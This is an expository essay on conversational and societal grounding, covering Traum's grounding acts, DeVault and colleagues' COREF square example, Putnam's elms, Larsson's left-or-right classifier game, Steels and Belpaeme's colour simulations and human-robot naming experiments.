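*Unconfounding Common Ground* raises the more general problem that many experiments can't distinguish the effect of common ground from the effect of information both people merely happen to have. A proper test would keep the information the same and vary only whether it is common ground. The tangram experiment doesn't do this, because the pair learned all their shared information about the figures' names from each other. Comparing matchers with overhearers comes closer, since an overhearer hears the same words but can't ask about them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list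 such a comparison among the later studies that confirmed the theory's predictions.

### Turning the theory into an algorithm

In *A Computational Theory of Grounding in Natural Language Conversation*, Traum (1994) set out to develop a version that a computer could run during a conversation. He was working on TRAINS, a University of Rochester dialogue system for discussing plans to move goods by rail.

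He found Clark and Schaefer's phases hard to use because a program often can't determine which phase it is in. Suppose a person says "Move the boxcar to Corning", then "and load it with oranges", and the program replies "ok". On Clark and Schaefer's analysis, the two instructions form a single presentation. But if the program replies "ok" after each instruction, there are two contributions, and the first presentation ended at "Corning". The person's words up to "Corning" are the same in both cases, so the program can't determine from them whether the presentation is over.

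Clark and Schaefer acknowledge that people sometimes identify the phases only in retrospect. That is no problem for someone studying a transcript, but a program has to decide what to do next. Traum also wasn't satisfied with their answer to the regress of acceptances. If each acceptance needs less evidence than the last, the requirement must eventually drop to zero, and he saw no clear way to tell when an acceptance needs hardly any evidence and when it needs none.

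He replaced the phases with *grounding acts*, each of which a speaker can perform in a single utterance. The seven acts are initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement and cancel. "Acknowledge" covers all five of Clark and Schaefer's kinds of evidence, and an acknowledgement doesn't need to be acknowledged in turn.

The acts build up a *discourse unit*, a piece of content that the speakers ground together. Whoever starts the unit is its initiator, and the other person is the responder. At any moment the unit is in one of seven states:

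| State | What has happened | What should normally come next |
|---|---|---|
| S | Nobody has started the unit | The initiator starts it |
| 1 | The initiator has said something that still needs acknowledging | The responder acknowledges it |
| 2 | The responder has asked for a repair | The initiator makes the repair |
| 3 | The responder has corrected the initiator | The initiator acknowledges the correction |
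| 4 | The initiator has asked the responder for a repair | The responder makes the repair |
| F | The content is grounded | Someone starts a new unit |
| D | The speakers have abandoned the unit | Someone starts a new unit |

The current state, the act and the speaker's role together determine the next state, so the program can always track which state the unit is in. After "Move the boxcar to Corning", the unit is in state 1, whatever happens later. The program can say "ok", which moves the unit to state F, or wait. If the person adds something about the oranges before the program responds, that is a continue act and the unit stays in state 1.

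A short dialogue from Kruijff-Korbayová's teaching slides shows how a repair works. A person tells the program, "Move the boxcar to Bath." This initiate act moves the unit from state S to state 1. In Traum's model, the program now records that the person *intends* the two of them to treat Bath as the destination, but it does not yet record this as a mutual belief.

The program asks, "Bath?" This requests a repair, so the unit moves to state 2 and the person is obliged to respond. The person makes the repair by saying, "Oh, Corning." The program replaces Bath with Corning in its record of what the person intends, and the unit returns to state 1 because the new destination also needs acknowledging. When the program says "OK", the unit reaches F and the program moves the corrected instruction into its store of mutual beliefs. If the program had treated the first utterance as common ground as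 soon as it heard it, it would have stored the wrong town.

The F state is only a best guess. If the person later says "I mean, Avon", the repair reopens the unit and returns it to state 1.

The chatbot's question about Lisbon fits the same pattern. It requests a repair, the woman's "yes" counts as the repair even though it corrects nothing, and the packing list acknowledges the repair. But one could also say that the chatbot had already understood her and was showing it. Traum admits that many such checks are in between. They work as acknowledgements if the guess is right and as requests for repair if it is wrong, but in his model each check has to be classified as one or the other.

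The model also treats each unit as either grounded or not, so it can't represent one that is only partly understood. In one TRAINS conversation, a speaker asked which route the other wanted to take, and the reply was "took to Avon". The person replying had evidently understood that the question was about a route but wasn't sure of the destination.

Traum later sketched a way to allow for degrees. The value of performing an act *a* to ground some content *c* is

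U(*a*, *c*) = GC(*c*) × [G(*c*, *a*) − G(*c*)] / C(*a*).

Here GC(*c*) is how important it is to ground the content, G(*c*) is how well grounded it is already, G(*c*, *a*) is how well grounded it would be after the act, and C(*a*) is the cost of the act. The denominator accounts for Clark and Brennan's point about media. Typing "okay" takes more effort than saying it, so it is worth doing less often. The formula doesn't specify how to measure any of these quantities. DeVault and Stone, in *Pursuing and Demonstrating Understanding in Dialogue*, raise a similar concern about models based on grounding acts. They argue that real speakers go through periods of uncertainty in which they weigh the burden of another question against the risk of a lasting misunderstanding, and that a rule requiring every contribution to be acknowledged only approximates this.

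### Marking the acts in real dialogues

Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, used Traum's acts to label about 10,000 utterances from two collections of dialogues. In Meetup, which is written, two people move around a grid of virtual rooms and try to meet, although each can see only the room they are in. In Spot the Difference, which is spoken, two people on an audio call try to find the small differences between their pictures.

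The researchers divided "acknowledge" into four types: a listener can acknowledge *explicitly* ("okay"), *repeat back* the information, *use* it in a reply, or *move on* to something else when no reply is necessary. They also graded how well each unit was grounded. The grade was high if the listener repeated the information back, medium if the listener used it or said "okay", and low if the listener moved on. A fourth grade covered ambiguous cases.

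In one Meetup dialogue, a player asks where the other is. The second player answers that he is at a staircase but there's no plant. His answer grounds the question by using it and initiates a new unit about the staircase. The first player asks whether she should come and look for him. The annotators marked this as moving on, so the staircase got a low grade. He tells her to stay there. They marked her next question, "where?", as a request for repair and his reply, "stairs with no plants", as a repair. Her "okay" grounds the unit. The low grade for the staircase seems justified, since he had to describe it again.

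Two annotators agreed well on the acts. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, were 0.81 for Meetup and 0.78 for Spot the Difference. They found these numbers of each act:

| Act | Meetup (written, 5,131 utterances) | Spot the Difference (spoken, 4,934 utterances) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | 2,633 | 3,723 |
| Explicit acknowledgement | 364 | 1,233 |
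| Repeat back | 10 | 153 |
| Use | 1,273 | 542 |
| Move on | 937 | 117 |
| Repair | 86 | 977 |
| Request repair | 42 | 339 |
| Request acknowledgement | 1 | 3 |
| Cancel | 4 | 2 |

About 60 per cent of the acknowledgements in the spoken dialogues were explicit, compared with 14 per cent in the written ones. Clark and Brennan would predict this if typing "okay" takes more effort than saying it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of typing, because the tasks also differed. Finding small differences between pictures probably takes more checking than finding a room, which may also be why the spoken dialogues contain eleven times as many repairs.

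Grounding could also take a long time. Most units in Meetup were grounded by the next utterance, but one took 13 utterances, and the longest in Spot the Difference took 85. Speakers in Spot the Difference returned 630 times to units that had seemed settled, so a system that discards a unit once it reaches F would often lose something it needs.

Traum designed his grounding acts so that a program could identify them as they happen. Human annotators could mostly do this, but in 171 places in the spoken dialogues they needed later utterances to decide on a label, and in Meetup they went back and changed 23 labels. An "uh huh" could mean that the listener had understood or merely that they were still listening. When one speaker said "two shapes", heard a "yeah", and then said "two polygon shapes", it was hard to tell whether the second phrase was a repair or just the rest of an interrupted sentence.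 The annotators decided by listening to the recording again.

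## Can a system have one kind of grounding without the other?

A program can answer every question about what it meant and still use a word wrongly. In *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (2006), DeVault, Oved and Stone describe a program that kept calling a rectangle a square, and ask what it would need before anyone could say that it meant *square* by "square". They argue that the program has to work at keeping its use of the word in line with everyone else's, and that a camera, the obvious answer, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Their argument shows that a single speaker can do without a perceptual link to the thing she is talking about, but not that a whole community can.

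DeVault and colleagues write about *perceptual grounding*, by which they mean the sensory part of sensorimotor grounding.

### A rectangle called a square

The program, COREF, played a game in which it and a human user identified objects together. The user saw four shapes on a screen. COREF had labels for them, *a* to *d*, which the user couldn't see. In this round, COREF had to get the user to pick out *a*, a solid red rectangle.

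COREF began with "it's a square". The user asked whether it meant a rectangle, and COREF said no. When the user asked which square, COREF replied "the square". The user then said "there is no square", but COREF ignored this and added that the square was solid.

The mistake came from COREF's rule for classifying shapes. It counted an object *x* as a square if

*x* is a rectangle and length(*x*) / width(*x*) ≤ 1 + ε.

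The number ε (epsilon) is a tolerance. A perfect square has a ratio of exactly 1, but measurements are rarely exact, so this kind of classifier has to accept ratios slightly above 1. If ε is 0.05, it correctly counts a shape that measures 10.2 by 10 as a square. If ε is 0.4, it also counts a shape that measures 13 by 10 as a square. DeVault and colleagues give no value for ε because their argument doesn't depend on it.

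Most people would say that COREF didn't mean *square* when it said "square", but the reason is less clear. Its rule was wrong. It had no camera, and worked from a description of the scene that its programmers had written by hand, much as SHRDLU did. It also ignored the user's corrections. DeVault and colleagues try to find out which of these failings matters, and they reject any test that ordinary human speakers would also fail.

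### Putnam's elms and beeches

The human speaker they have in mind comes from Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam, a philosopher, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet "elm" referred to elms when he used it, and "beech" to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen note in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that if such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we take him to have said something false. His statement would be true if his word "beech" also covered elms.

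Putnam explained this by a *division of linguistic labour*. He compared a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others sell them, and others test whether the metal is gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only the testers need to be able to test for the metal, because the rest can "borrow" the word's meaning from them. *Metacognition and abstract concepts* gives another example, in which someone who has learned that deer live in beech woods can look for deer with a friend who knows which trees are beeches.

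DeVault and colleagues use this speaker to reject three conditions that might have explained what was wrong with COREF.

Putnam's speaker can talk about elms even if he knows only that they are trees that drop their leaves in autumn, which is also true of beeches. He could even believe something false about them, such as that every elm is under 30 metres tall. Many philosophers once held that a speaker means a particular thing by a word only if she associates the word with properties that only that thing has. COREF's rule fails this test because it picks out some oblongs as well as squares, but the test would also wrongly rule out Putnam's speaker.

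An engineer might prefer to require that the speaker be able to sort things correctly by sight. It is hard to say whether COREF would qualify if it had a camera and could identify squares 90 per cent of the time. But any reasonable threshold would also exclude Putnam's speaker, who can only guess which of two trees is the elm and which is the beech. Someone who confuses gloves with mittens may not fully understand the word "glove", as Larsson observed, but he can still be talking about gloves when he says he has lost one.

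The last condition requires only that the speaker has perceived the thing at some time and that his internal symbol gets its meaning from that contact. This allows for mistakes, because someone who has seen one elm may not recognise the next. But someone who has only read about elms can point at a beech and ask, "Is that an elm?" The correct answer is no, because the question is about elms even though the speaker has never perceived one.

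Research on people born blind suggests that a person can mean *blue* by "blue" without contact with the colour. The National Eye Institute (2021) reported on research at Johns Hopkins University in which people born blind understood, much as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 blind children with 72 sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. Some blind children said words like "blue" and "see", but sighted children were, by the study's estimate, about seven times as likely to say highly visual words. The two groups didn't differ significantly on abstract words or words for sounds. Seeing a thing evidently makes its name easier to learn, though it isn't essential.

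Borrowed knowledge can also have gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Most people would still say the blind participants were talking about bears, despite this gap in their knowledge.

"Square" may support the argument less well than "elm" does. Putnam thought that some words, such as "chair", involve no division of labour, and few people consult an expert about squares. DeVault and colleagues reply that people can be ignorant or mistaken about chairs and sofas too. That is true, but if a speaker couldn't tell a chair from a table, we would wonder whether he had learned the word at all.

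### What societal grounding requires

DeVault and colleagues conclude that COREF's real failing was its lack of commitment to the word. They define what was missing as follows. An agent *A* has *societally grounded* an internal symbol *S* in a meaning *M* if it meets both of these conditions:

- D1: *S* means *M*, for one of two reasons:
  1. *A* has connected *S* to instances of *M* through perception.
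  2. *A* has heard another member of the community, *B*, use a term by which *B* in fact meant *M*, and *A* uses *S* to represent what *B* meant.
- D2: *A* is committed to using *S* actively and consistently, in two ways:
  1. *A* treats *S* as a way to represent what other speakers mean. When someone credibly asserts or implies something involving *S*, *A* reconciles it with its own beliefs and its own way of recognising *M*.
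  2. *A* treats *S* as a way to represent what it perceives, and reconciles its perceptions with its beliefs and its way of recognising *M*.

On their view, a speaker means *M* by a word only if she represents the word's meaning with a symbol that meets D1 and D2.

D1 is about where a word's meaning came from, and D2 is about what the speaker does with it afterwards. Suppose Putnam's speaker believes that about 93 per cent of elms are no taller than 30 metres. He asks a local expert whether a nearby tree, which is 32.7 metres tall, is an elm, and she says it is. He meets D1 because he got the word from other people. To meet D2, he has to use her answer, for instance by lowering his estimate and noting what the tree looks like. He would still have to use her answer if he had learned the word by seeing an elm himself, because seeing one tree doesn't tell him which others are the same kind.

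COREF ignored the statement "there is no square" because it could interpret a user's words only as a clarification question or a move in the game. Even with a good camera, and after seeing a thousand squares, it would still have ignored the user. This example concerns whether perception is *sufficient* for meaning, which Putnam's trees don't address. DeVault and colleagues conclude that perceptual grounding isn't sufficient, and Benotti and Blackburn (2021) agree in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*.

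This is the weaker half of their case. People ignore corrections too. When a stubborn man insists that a rectangle is a square, we say he is wrong about squares, which implies that he means *square* by the word. It would be unfair to fail COREF for something we excuse in him. The best reply is that the man *can* take correction, and must have done so many times while learning to speak, whereas COREF had no way to use a remark of that kind. So the ignored remark matters mainly as evidence of that inability.

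COREF also failed D1, so teaching it to listen would not have been enough. It had neither perceived a square nor borrowed the word from anyone, and DeVault and colleagues admit in a footnote that it is very hard to say what its symbol meant, if anything.

### The repaired dialogue

DeVault and colleagues then describe how a hypothetical, improved COREF might have handled the same game. They suppose that it has already borrowed "square" from one of its users, which addresses D1.

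The improved program also starts by calling the rectangle a square, and the user again says there is no square. If the user is right, object *a* isn't a square, which conflicts with the program's rule. So the program interrupts the game to settle the disagreement and asks, "isn't the solid one a square?" The user says no. The program says "ok", adds that the target is not a square, and describes it as the solid one instead. It can then lower ε. If the rectangle measures 13 by 10, any ε below 0.3 will exclude it.

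On this account, COREF meant *square* by "square" all along and has now learned something about squares. DeVault and colleagues consider this an advantage over theories that treat the classifier as the word's meaning. On those theories, lowering ε would change what COREF meant by "square", and its first remark would have been true in COREF's private sense of the word.

A program described ten years later in Schlangen's *Grounding, Justification, Adaptation* (2016) comes fairly close to the repaired dialogue. Schlangen trained classifiers for 933 words on photographs in which people had described particular objects. In one exchange, a user asked the program to find the pavement. It selected part of the picture and asked whether that was correct. The user answered "This is not a pavement", and the program stored the correction as a label for adapting its classifiers. In an informal test, one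 new user supplied more than 40 such facts in half an hour. Schlangen doesn't report whether they made the program better at finding pavements.

### Societal grounding and common ground

If the robot and its owner agreed to call her greenish mug "the blue mug", that would be common ground between them, but it wouldn't change what "blue" means in English. If the robot retrained its classifier for "blue" on the mug, it would get worse at finding blue things for everyone else. It should instead record that this owner calls this mug blue.

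Societal grounding concerns what a word means in a whole language community, while common ground belongs to the people in a particular conversation. If COREF's user had given in and accepted "the square" as a name for the rectangle, the two would have had enough common ground to finish the game, but COREF would still have had the wrong meaning for "square."

A system can't always tell which kind of grounding a disagreement concerns. DeVault and colleagues ask what it should do when users use the same term differently, since the term may have two meanings or one user may be wrong. They leave open whether the system should challenge every unexpected use or go along with each user and pool the evidence.

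Societal grounding and common ground are easy to confuse partly because Clark's communal common ground includes vocabulary. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) calls a community's conventional words its *communal lexicon*, such as "myocardial" among doctors or "Noe Valley" among San Franciscans. Societal grounding keeps one doctor's use of "myocardial" in line with other doctors' use, while common ground lets her say it to a particular colleague without explaining it.

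The other reason is that a single remark can contribute to both kinds of grounding. *Symbol, Conversational, and Societal Grounding with a Toy Robot* (Kennington and Plane, 2017) gives the example of a child who looks at a pine cone and feels it, while a nearby adult says "that's a pine cone". The adult can say this because she already knows what English speakers call such things, which is societal grounding. The child connects the words with how the object looks and feels, which is semantic grounding. Both now also assume that the child has heard the name, which is communicative grounding.

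*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* found that most of the people an average speaker meets don't share her exact concept of a common noun, judging by which things they consider similar, and that people are relatively unaware of this. They may still be talking about the same things, but the finding suggests that D2 leaves people with less work than one might expect, because they can only reconcile differences they notice.

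### Where the borrowing ends

Putnam's speaker can borrow the meaning of "elm" only if someone else already has it, and DeVault and colleagues accept this. In their account, a chain of borrowing ends with an "expert", someone who has perceived the thing, relies on that experience when she uses the word, and understands the thing well enough that others choose to borrow from her. Any speaker can be an expert on something.

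A community could consist of only programs like the improved COREF, all without sensors, each of which borrowed the word "square" from another. They could correct each other constantly and come to agree about everything. D1 requires that the lender actually meant *square*, but each lender's meaning depends on another lender's, and no program in the chain has ever perceived a square. The programs are like Harnad's learner who has only a Chinese dictionary.

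Perceptual grounding is therefore unnecessary only for speakers taken one at a time. For things like elms and squares, someone in the community still needs it. (DeVault and colleagues limit their paper to perceptible things, though they suspect that societal grounding also helps to explain how people talk about things that nobody has ever perceived.)

It is less clear what the community's link has to consist of. Putnam wrote that we could hardly use the word "elm" if nobody had a way of recognising elms, which suggests that the expert must be good at telling them from other trees. His discussion of water suggests a weaker requirement, that contact with the substance is enough. "Water" already referred to H₂O in 1750 because that was what people had been pointing at and drinking, just as "gold" referred to gold before anyone could reliably tell it from fool's gold.

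Frequent contact with the things a word refers to helps secure its reference. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, holds that a name is typically connected to its bearer through many encounters, not only the occasion when it was first given. The same is plausible for "elm", so if one expert mistakes a beech for an elm, "elm" won't become a word for beeches.

A person can repeat a word without borrowing its meaning. If someone hears of Lisbon and names her cat after it because she likes the sound, she has borrowed the name but not the reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) cites Kripke for the view that a speaker borrows a reference only if she intends to. DeVault and colleagues' D1 similarly requires *A* to use *S* to represent what *B* meant, but they don't say what would make this true of a program. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the intention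 could be very slight, since small children refer to things without being able to explain reference or speech communities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists borrowed reference as one of three replies to sceptics about language models, so it matters whether a machine can have even a slight intention of this kind.

### Commitment without senses

The improved COREF still has no camera, so it is unclear how it could satisfy the perceptual half of D2. Read literally, that half says what an agent must do *when* it perceives something. A program that never perceives anything can't break such a rule, but that isn't enough to meet the requirement.

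A stricter reading would require an agent to be *able* to use what it perceives. A program that takes only text would fail this test, but so would a person born blind when she uses the word "blue". DeVault and colleagues can't accept a test that implies she can't use the word meaningfully.

One compromise is to apply the requirement to a speaker's vocabulary as a whole. A blind speaker can't check "blue" by looking, but she can check thousands of other words by touch, hearing, taste or smell, while a text-only program can't check any. This revives a version of Harnad's view that people can do without direct contact for many of their words, but not all.

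Mandelkern and Linzen offer a thought experiment against the compromise. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his words refer to things. If that is right, even the compromise requires too much. But Izzy is human, and readers probably assume that he is frustrated and really wants to get out. Those assumptions may be much of the reason people would judge that his words refer to things.

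DeVault and colleagues say that societal grounding would justify attributing meaning to a system with "little perceptual experience", which is more than none. COREF can't settle the question, because it used a hand-written description of the scene in place of perception. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats social grounding as a matter of degree and considers it weak in language models, which can act only through language. By that standard, a text-only system could do well on the linguistic half of D2 without meeting any of the perceptual half.

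### Four combinations

In the table below, a system counts as semantically grounded only if camera images or other sensor readings connect some of its words to things. Anyone who thinks borrowed meaning is enough could move some systems up from the bottom row.

Kennington and Plane planned to teach words to Cozmo, a small toy robot with a black-and-white camera, through conversation, using a person's facial expressions as feedback. In early experiments, their word classifiers chose the right object about half the time. Clark lists talking bathroom scales among machines that only talk one way. They announce "165 pounds" because of the weight on them, but can't answer a question about it. His list also includes the airport recording that says "Welcome to Denver", which would play the same message in Dallas. The original COREF belongs with the packing-list chatbot because it could answer questions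 about what it meant, even though it couldn't accept that there was no square.

| | Some communicative grounding | Little or no communicative grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data connect some words to things | Schlangen's picture program; Kennington and Plane's toy robot, as planned | The mug-fetching robot; talking bathroom scales |
| No sensor data | COREF; the packing-list chatbot | A recording that says "Welcome to Denver"; an automated dictionary |

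## Can conversation itself connect words to the world?

When Schlangen's user told the program that it hadn't found the pavement, he was trying to direct it to the right part of the picture, but he also told it something about what "pavement" means. Larsson, in *Grounding as a side-effect of grounding*, argues that words commonly become connected to things this way. As people talk to make sure they understand each other, they adjust what their words refer to. Semantic grounding can therefore be a side effect of communicative grounding. Larsson claims this for at least some expressions, such as nouns for concrete things, but not for all of language.

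### Agreeing on facts and agreeing on words

Larsson distinguishes two things speakers do in conversation. *Information coordination* is agreeing on facts and on which questions matter. *Language coordination* is agreeing on how to talk, including what words mean.

A single remark can both build common ground and connect a word to the world. In *Towards a formal view of corrective feedback*, Larsson and Cooper (2009) discuss a recorded exchange in which a small boy, Adam, asks his mother where his plate is. She replies, "You mean your saucer?" Her question may only be a request for repair, to find out which object to look for. But Adam also hears another name for the thing he called a plate, which gives him a reason to apply "saucer" to things like it, and perhaps to stop calling them plates.

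Larsson and Cooper point out that it may not matter to Adam's learning whether his mother intended to teach him. He may therefore get a better idea of what a saucer is as a side effect of her trying to understand one request.

### The left-or-right game

Larsson uses a very simple game to show how this could work in a machine. Two agents, A and B, face a framed surface on a wall. A puts an object in the frame and says "left" or "right". B looks at the object and checks whether its own classifier gives the same answer. If it does, B says "okay". If it doesn't, B assumes that A has used the word correctly, says "aha" and adjusts the classifier.

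B starts with the classifier for "right" described earlier, with weights of 0.800 and 0.010 and a threshold of 0.090. When A and B disagree, B changes each weight by a standard training rule:

new weight = old weight + η × (target − output) × coordinate.

The target is 1 if A said "right" and 0 otherwise. The output is B's verdict, also 1 or 0. The learning rate, η (eta), controls how much each correction changes the weights. When A and B agree, the target minus the output is 0, so the weights stay the same.

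Larsson gives the weights after one correction, 0.808 and 0.200, but the steps are easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that the first coordinate is the object's distance to the right of the centre, the second is its height above the centre, and η is 0.5. A puts an object at (0.100, 0.300), a little to the right, and says "right". B's score is

0.800 × 0.100 + 0.010 × 0.300 = 0.083,

which is just below the threshold, so B disagrees. The target minus the output is 1, and the new weights are

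0.800 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.100 = 0.850

0.010 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.300 = 0.160.

The same object now scores

0.850 × 0.100 + 0.160 × 0.300 = 0.133,

so B counts it as being to the right. The two agents have added a fact to their common ground, that this object is on the right. B's word "right" also now covers a slightly different part of the surface.

One correction isn't enough, and it can cause new mistakes. B's second weight is now sixteen times as large, so height affects whether B calls something "right", which it shouldn't. An object at (−0.050, 0.900), slightly left of centre but near the top, now scores about 0.102, and B would wrongly put it on the right. The correction also affects phrases that contain "right". Larsson defines "far right" by multiplying the threshold by 1.4, which raises it to 0.126. B would now call the object at (0.100, 0.300) "far right", although it did not even call it "right"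 before the correction. More rounds with objects in different places should correct such errors, because a straight line can separate left from right and this type of classifier can learn any such distinction.

The thesis is about speakers who can already perceive the things they are discussing. B could see the object and measure its position before A said anything, and without those abilities A's remark would have taught it nothing. But the camera wasn't enough, because B also needed to know where English speakers draw the line between "left" and "right", and it couldn't learn that by looking at the wall. Harnad's network also needed someone to tell it the correct names, and Larsson adds that ordinary conversation can do this without anyone setting out to teach.

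In the game as described, A is always the teacher, but Larsson suggests a version in which the agents swap roles after every round. Suppose A's line between "left" and "right" is 10 cm to the right of the centre and B's is 30 cm to the right. A calls an object at 20 cm "right", so B moves its line towards the centre. In the next round, B calls an object at 15 cm "left", so A moves its line outwards. Larsson expects the two to converge on a meaning that may be new to both. They would then understand each other very well, although someone who puts the line in the centre would disagree with both.

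### Ten agents invent colour words

Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, had already simulated a larger game of this type, in which no agent was the teacher. They wanted to know how a group of robots could come to share colour words if nobody programmed the colours in. Their ten simulated agents began with no words or colour categories. Their world consisted of 1,269 colour chips, represented by measurements of the light that real chips reflect.

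In each round, two agents see the same few chips. The speaker privately chooses one and looks for a category that fits that chip and none of the others. It then says the word it associates most strongly with the category, or invents a word from random syllables if it has none. The hearer points to the chip it thinks the speaker means. If it is right, each agent strengthens its own link between the word and the category it used. If it is wrong, both weaken that link, and the speaker points to the correct chip so that the hearer can adjust. A hearer that doesn't know the word also learns it from the speaker's pointing.

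The agents eventually succeeded in up to 90 per cent of rounds. To find out the effect of talking, Steels and Belpaeme also ran populations whose agents only practised telling chips apart, each by itself. These agents became almost perfect at it, but their categories differed. The table gives the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, where 0 means the sets are identical. Each range covers five populations.

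| | Two agents from the same population | Two agents from different populations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that practised alone | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Agents that also talked | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |

Agents that talked to each other had nearly the same categories, while agents from populations that never met did not. The comparison within the bottom row is better evidence for the effect of talking than the comparison between the rows, because populations with no contact were also closer together in the bottom row. They can't have agreed on categories, so something else must have reduced the distances too.

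The agents that practised alone suggest that semantic grounding does not always require conversation. They formed colour categories that worked well for them without exchanging a word. *The grounding and sharing of symbols* (2008) distinguishes "physical" symbol grounding, an individual's own link between things and internal categories, from "social" symbol grounding, in which a group negotiates shared words and meanings. The solitary agents had only physical grounding. Talking gave the other agents a shared vocabulary and aligned their categories.

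Colours in real scenes are not evenly spread, so people who see the same clusters of colour might form the same categories even without talking. Steels and Belpaeme tested this using pixels from photographs of natural and urban scenes. Categories formed from the photographs varied about half as much as those formed from evenly spread colours, but they still weren't the same.

DeVault and colleagues object that the model has no standard for using a word correctly, so it treats every failure to communicate alike. They think using a word correctly but being misunderstood is very different from misusing it but being understood. Suppose a population has settled on "wabo" for red, and an established agent uses it for a red chip. A newcomer misunderstands and points to an orange one. Both agents weaken their links, even though the speaker used the word correctly. Next, the newcomer says "wabo" to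 mean an orange chip when the other chips are blue and green. The hearer picks the orange chip because it is the closest to red. The round counts as a success, so both agents strengthen the links they used, even though the newcomer misused the word. By the population's own standard, this is worse than treating all failures alike, because the model rewards a mistake.

The objection is weaker at the start of the simulation, when there is no established usage to get wrong. Even later, a population can maintain its language although none of its agents can tell which one made a mistake. Steels and Belpaeme regularly replaced an old agent with a new one that had learned nothing, and communication remained successful unless they did this too often. The new agents were outnumbered and picked up the existing words.

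A robot that talks with people, by contrast, is using a language that already exists, so it can get words wrong. If its owner works out what it meant by a misused word and hands it the right object, the robot should not treat this as evidence that it used the word correctly. Societal grounding is meant to prevent that mistake, but Steels and Belpaeme's rule for updating the links does not prevent it.

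### Robots that see less than their partners

Steels and Belpaeme gave all their agents the same colour vision. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, criticises them for leaving out much of the variation between people. A robot and a person usually differ far more than two people do. They may look at the same table without the robot recognising that one of the objects on it is a can.

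Chai, She and colleagues, in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (2014), studied this situation with NAO, a small humanoid robot. A person and the robot faced a table with ten everyday objects. The person had a sheet with secret names for six of them, such as "Mary" for a blue can, and had to teach the robot which object had which name. Twenty-four people each did this four times with different sets of objects, which gave 96 dialogues.

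The researchers controlled how many objects the robot could recognise. In half of the dialogues it failed to recognise 10 or 30 per cent of them, and in the other half 60 or 90 per cent. They also varied the robot's replies. In the low-effort condition it only accepted or rejected what the person said, with replies like "Got it". In the high-effort condition it also described what it saw, with replies like "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". The person decided when the task was finished, so finishing meant they *believed* the robot had learned the names. The researchers stopped a dialogue if the robot learned nothing for three minutes.

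| Robot's replies | Objects it couldn't recognise | Dialogues in which the person believed they had succeeded | Correct names in those dialogues (average out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 10 or 30% | 17 of 24 | 3.47 |
| Low effort | 60 or 90% | 14 of 24 | 2.36 |
| High effort | 10 or 30% | 6 of 24 | 3.67 |
| High effort | 60 or 90% | 6 of 24 | 3.67 |

People were much more likely to think they had succeeded when the robot said less. But when it recognised few of the objects and gave only short replies, it learned fewer than half of the names on average, even in the dialogues that people thought had gone well. A robot can point at the wrong object on a crowded table and say "Got it", and the person may not notice. If it says it sees an orange bottle, the person can tell it has misunderstood.

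Chai and colleagues think this is why the high-effort robot convinced fewer people, but the robot's own errors may also have contributed. Its descriptions introduced more things that the person could refer back to, and its software was worse at tracking them. When the robot failed to recognise most objects, the software correctly tracked what the person was referring to 60.5 per cent of the time in the high-effort condition, compared with 74.2 per cent in the low-effort one. Some people may have failed to finish because the robot lost track of the conversation, rather than because its descriptions had exposed an error.

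The effect on the names themselves was also uncertain in these dialogues, falling just short of statistical significance. A second round provides better evidence. People repeated the 53 unfinished tasks while a researcher behind the scenes checked and corrected the robot's language processing. When the robot recognised few objects, describing them raised the average number of correct names from 3.25 to 4.50, but it made little difference when the robot recognised most of them. These averages come from only 28 dialogues, but they fit what one would expect, since a description is most useful when the two partners see different things.

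One of Chai and colleagues' sample dialogues shows how such a robot can learn more than a name. The person asks whether it sees a blue can behind the car. The robot doesn't see a can, but it sees an unknown blue object there and asks if that is the one. The person says yes and adds that it is called Mary. The robot then stores both "can" and "Mary" for an object that its vision software couldn't classify. It adds such facts only after the person has confirmed them, so the semantic grounding here depends on the communicative grounding.

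This connects the word "can" to a single object. It doesn't teach the robot what cans look like, so the robot might fail to recognise another can on the same table. Chai and colleagues expected the stored facts to help robots learn words more generally, but left that for future work.

*Symbol and Communicative Grounding Through Object Permanence with a Mobile Robot* (Torres-Fonseca, Henry and Kennington, 2022) deals with a different mismatch between people and robots. A person who turns away from a cup still knows it is there, but a robot may have no record of anything outside its camera's view. The robot in the paper moved around a scene, discovered objects and learned from people what to call them. It remembered objects it could no longer see by using SLAM, a technique for building a map while working out the robot's own position on it.

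People spoke significantly more to the robot when it had this memory than when it didn't, and the robot correctly identified significantly more of the objects it had learned about. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the memory helped with both kinds of grounding. However, when people said more, the robot also had more chances to learn, which may account for part of its advantage in identifying objects.

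### Abstract words and mistaken partners

Larsson's method requires an object that can be perceived, such as the one A puts in the frame and calls "right", so it can't be used for a loan or a Tuesday. People do use conversation to agree on what abstract words mean, for example when two friends argue about whether a gift with conditions is a loan. The left-or-right game doesn't explain how such a conversation connects "loan" to anything, because B has no sensor reading to classify. Larsson's wider theory also includes the part of a word's meaning that lets people draw inferences from it, and this part is probably more important for abstract words.

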